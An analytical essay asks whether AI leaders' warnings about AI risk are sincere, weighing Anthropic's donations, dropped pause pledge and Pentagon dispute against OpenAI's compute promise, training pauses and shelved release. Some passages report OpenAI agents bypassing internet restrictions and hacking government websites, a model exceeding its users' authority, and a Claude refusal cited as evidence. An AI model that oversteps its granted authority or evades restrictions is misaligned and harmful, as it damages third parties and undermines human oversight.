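Anthropic gave $20 million in February and $20 million in July to Public First Action, the policy group behind the Public First committees. The company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, so the two gifts equal about eleven hours of revenue. Amodei's personal donation of $1 million is about 0.005% of the value of his stake at the offer price, comparable to a $10 donation from someone with $200,000.

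The gifts could also recoup their cost if they lead to rules that burden competitors, as Anthropic's critics suspect. The larger downside was political. The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by PYMNTS, said the second gift might reignite the company's feud with the White House, which would have given a leader who cared only about profit some reason to stay quiet.

Anthropic said nobody could use its donation to Public First Action to influence an election, but CNA's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* reports that the group also supports two committees that back candidates. If Anthropic pays for the group's public education work, other donors' money can go to campaigns.

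None of these sums is large for the people involved. Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, about seven times Public First's total. A billionaire who warns about AI could afford to make its regulation a central political issue.

### Pledges that became expensive

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team, over four years. Sutskever and Jan Leike would lead the team, which was to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The promise didn't cover computing power OpenAI secured later, so if its total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total.

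Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had never given the team the promised share and had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team.

A strategic leader would gladly have promised this computing power, because the promise attracted researchers and praise immediately, while the company would have to give up the computing power only later and nobody could enforce the promise. Delivering the computing power would have been good evidence that OpenAI's leaders feared losing control of AI. They may have had that fear and still decided each month that customers' needs came first, which is how moral seduction would work.

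Anthropic's best-known promise was to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It made this promise in its first safety policy, published in September 2023, and rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

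The old pledge was easy for Anthropic to keep while its models were weak, and the company dropped it as it was becoming harder to keep. A legitimate argument for dropping it is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But founders justify building AI at all partly on the premise that "We will stop if it becomes too dangerous", and Anthropic has made that premise depend on what its competitors do.

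Suppose, for illustration, that a strategic leader would have a 90% chance of dropping such a pledge and a sincere leader a 60% chance. If a leader dropped it, the chance that they are sincere would fall from 50% to 40%. The change is modest because a sincere leader under competitive pressure might well drop it too.

Anthropic's business plan is harder to reconcile with Amodei's warnings. According to thezvi, the prospectus centres the plan on AI systems that help build better AI, and says the company will lose to its rivals without them. In September, Amodei gave this process as one of two reasons he had become more worried. He may believe both that the process is dangerous and that Anthropic must lead it, but the company has not given it up in response to his warning.

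### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon later asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted two exceptions, for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans, and in February 2026 Amodei publicly refused to drop them. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

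Hegseth made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

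The appeals court held that the Pentagon needed only a reasonable concern about security. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence, which included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The Pentagon argued that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent, which nobody had shown.

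On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The Pentagon contract was worth just over two days of Anthropic's revenue at its early 2026 rate. The designation cost the company more because it also stopped military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. By its own estimate, Anthropic has lost billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Anthropic is suing the government, so it has a reason to make its losses sound large.

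The prospectus is a better source, because Anthropic could be liable for a false statement in it. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026) reports that Anthropic says there that holding to the limits has cost it revenue. Anthropic also says in the prospectus that the Pentagon suggested it could use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law on industrial production, to force the company to give way. Nolan adds a warning that other customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. The losses are hard to see in total revenue, though, which in the first half of 2026 was more than thirteen times that of a year earlier.

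A leader who cared only about profit would more likely have accepted vaguer wording than refused. The refusal had some commercial benefits, since it made Anthropic look principled to customers and researchers who distrust the military. If the dispute costs $2 billion in sales a year, an increase of about 4.5% in Anthropic's other business would make up the loss, given that its revenue was running at about $44 billion a year in the first nine months of 2026. But Amodei could not have counted on that increase in February, when the president and the Pentagon were both against him.

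OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the breakdown and said it contained similar limits. If the limits were similar, part of what Anthropic lost may be due to how it negotiated and how publicly it objected. If they were weaker, the comparison makes Anthropic's refusal more impressive. The nine months since then also count in Amodei's favour, because he could have ended the dispute by giving way before the share sale. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official said on television, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, that the company was still a supply-chain risk.

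Anthropic's refusal was narrow. The military kept using Claude in its operations against Iran after the talks collapsed, and the founders' letter in the prospectus lists intelligence collection among the company's government work. The same Pentagon official, Emil Michael, said the company's terms also ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, though most accounts mention only the two exceptions.

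In a court filing, 17 former national security officials argued that the Anthropic ruling would discourage other developers from setting limits. They wrote that no company can keep a safety commitment if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation (quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). If they are right, the next executive who refuses to drop a safeguard will know the consequences in advance, which will make the refusal even stronger evidence of conviction.

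### Training pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI stopped some of its work several times after its agents caused security incidents in the summer of 2026. Its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), describes a two-week pause in the training that prepares its newest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September it announced a broader pause on training its most capable models and on their use of tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

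That month OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model had not reliably stayed within the authority its users gave it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

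A pause in training can waste a lot of money because companies often have to pay for computing power whether or not they use it. Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $50 million a day. If half of that went to training and all the training capacity sat idle for two weeks, the company would waste about $350 million. The cost would probably be lower, since a company can use many of the same chips to serve paying customers.

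The lost time may hurt OpenAI more, because it held back a competing model while its main rival was ahead. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and thezvi judged in the autumn that it was clearly the best model available. OpenAI held back its model alone, whereas Anthropic, by thezvi's reading of the prospectus, will slow development only if the whole industry does.

But OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to pause training. Its agents had already attacked other organisations, and another incident could have led to lawsuits, new laws and lost customers. Most leaders would have paused in that position, whatever they thought about extinction. The pause was also useful publicity. The Los Angeles Times reported that an OpenAI spokeswoman mentioned it when reporters asked what the companies stood to gain from their warnings.

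The shelved release is somewhat better evidence, because OpenAI found the fault in its own tests and could have released the model with a warning. But customers would not have wanted an agent that exceeds its authority either. thezvi was already looking forward to version 6.2, which suggests that OpenAI lost a few months of sales rather than the whole investment.

Meta's delay of its Muse model complicates the division of leaders into those who warn about AI risk and those who reassure. Zuckerberg may take ordinary faults seriously, and pay to fix them, without expecting a catastrophe.

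### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists its main promises as internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

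Signatories gave up little by signing the document. Nvidia and Meta signed it alongside Anthropic, though Huang and Zuckerberg had both opposed a slowdown that month. If leaders who disagree about the danger all sign the same document, their signatures reveal almost nothing about what each of them believes.

The accord could still restrain the companies. Auditors may find problems that a company would rather hide, and employees and journalists can hold it to a public promise. Trump could also punish a company that embarrassed him, as the Pentagon dispute showed. It is also unclear whether a law would have passed without the accord. Trump opposed new regulation, and a spokesman for Leading the Future said in a statement quoted by NDTV Profit that an AI bill would need 60 votes in the Senate.

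The less charitable reading is that the companies signed to avoid a law. They made the promise five weeks before an election in which, according to an exit poll, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. A company that has accepted an auditor can tell lawmakers that the problem is already being dealt with. It can also replace a strict auditor, which it could not do with a regulator.

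The same question applies to Amodei's and Altman's promises to let in outside evaluators. Conrad Stosz, the former head of the government's testing office, now works for Transluce, an organisation that tests AI systems. He told the Associated Press that it was "a little ambiguous what embedded evaluators means", and asked whether they could investigate thoroughly without losing their independence. Andrew Strait, who recently left Britain's AI Security Institute, pointed out that AI has no universal testing standards like those in aviation.

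The promise could be worth a good deal under some terms and very little under others.

| Term | If the promise is a real constraint | If it is a way to avoid law |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and paying evaluators | An independent body does both. | The company does both. |
| Publishing findings | Evaluators publish without permission. | The company can delay or edit the report. |
| A serious failure | The release stops. | The company explains why it will go ahead. |
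| A bill with similar requirements | The company supports it. | The company says its promise makes the bill unnecessary. |

The early evidence is mixed. The companies plan to choose their own evaluators, who may favour whoever hires them. But Amodei also wants governments to make evaluators compulsory, so he is not offering Anthropic's promise as a substitute for law. And at least one evaluator, Transluce, has been willing to embarrass a company it has worked with. It revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites.

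### Present harms and catastrophic risk

A leader may make sacrifices to reduce one danger and only talk about another, so each action has to be matched to the danger it was meant to reduce. The last column of the table is a judgement, and a reader with different assumptions could reach a different one.

| Act | Main danger | Cost | Possible gain | Would a merely strategic leader do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
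| OpenAI's lobbying on the EU AI Act | Present harms | Almost none | Lighter duties | Almost certainly |
| Anthropic's $40 million to Public First Action | Catastrophic risk | Hours of revenue, and anger in the White House | Reputation, and rules that burden rivals | Probably |
| OpenAI's promise of computing power | Catastrophic risk | Little, since it reportedly didn't deliver | Praise and recruits | Yes, without delivering |
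| Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge | Catastrophic risk | Criticism | Freedom to keep up with rivals | Almost certainly |
| Anthropic's refusal of unrestricted military use | Present harms | A $200 million contract and further lost sales | Trust among some customers and staff | Probably not |
| OpenAI's training pauses | Both | Lost time and some idle computing power | Fewer lawsuits and incidents | Probably, after an accident |
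| OpenAI's shelved release | Both | A few months of sales | Avoids selling a faulty product | Perhaps |
| Signing the White House accord | Both | Very little | A weaker case for legislation | Almost certainly |

Amodei's refusal to allow the Pentagon unrestricted use of Anthropic's models is the only act in the table that was voluntary, expensive and hard to explain by profit. It is evidence that he is sincere about surveillance and autonomous weapons. It also makes him more believable on other subjects, since someone who has accepted a loss for one principle may hold others. But he could have refused for the same reasons even if he thought the chance of human extinction was zero.

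There is much less evidence that leaders have made sacrifices over catastrophic risk. Anthropic and OpenAI each made a promise that would have required sacrifices to keep, and neither promise lasted. OpenAI's pauses did require some sacrifice, but they followed accidents that had already harmed other organisations.

Anthropic's record on present harms is also mixed. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that governments could build surveillance states with AI. But under terms it announced in August 2025, it can train its models on consumers' conversations and keep the data for five years if they agree. Existing users saw the permission already switched on, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Freedom Bunker. The company also agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, but only after authors had sued, so the settlement is weak evidence of concern for them.

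### When safety is the product

Costly acts of this kind may be advertising, because Anthropic sells itself as the careful AI company and a visible sacrifice for safety might earn back more than it costs. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* notes that the prospectus describes the company as taking a "different approach from that of a typical company" to catastrophic AI risks. A business customer choosing between two similar models may prefer the one from the company that refused the Pentagon.

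*Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), a hostile opinion article, extends the charge to Anthropic's lobbying for limits on exports of advanced chips to China. Such limits would slow Chinese developers, whose cheap downloadable models compete with Claude. The limits also hurt Nvidia, which supplies Anthropic with chips and has invested in it. Amodei would probably favour the limits whether he feared a catastrophe from Chinese AI or competition from it, so we can't tell from the lobbying which concern is stronger.

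Anthropic's sacrifices for safety have some value as evidence even though the company benefits from its reputation for safety, because it has to make some of them to keep that reputation. A promise that attracts customers still restrains the company as long as breaking it would drive them away. But this gives Anthropic a reason to spend money on the precautions customers notice and neglect others.

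Precautions that nobody outside the company would see are therefore a better test. If an embedded evaluator found that Anthropic had delayed a model for months without telling customers or the press, advertising could not explain the delay. A leaked decision to skip such a precaution would be equally informative.

Another good test is whether a leader will accept a rule that hurts his own company more than its competitors. For Anthropic, that might be a limit on using AI to build more powerful AI, since its business plan depends on doing so. For OpenAI, it might be a legal duty to spend a fixed share of its computing power on safety, verified by an outside auditor. Either company could also give an independent body the authority to stop its training, and agree not to revoke it if a competitor pulled ahead.
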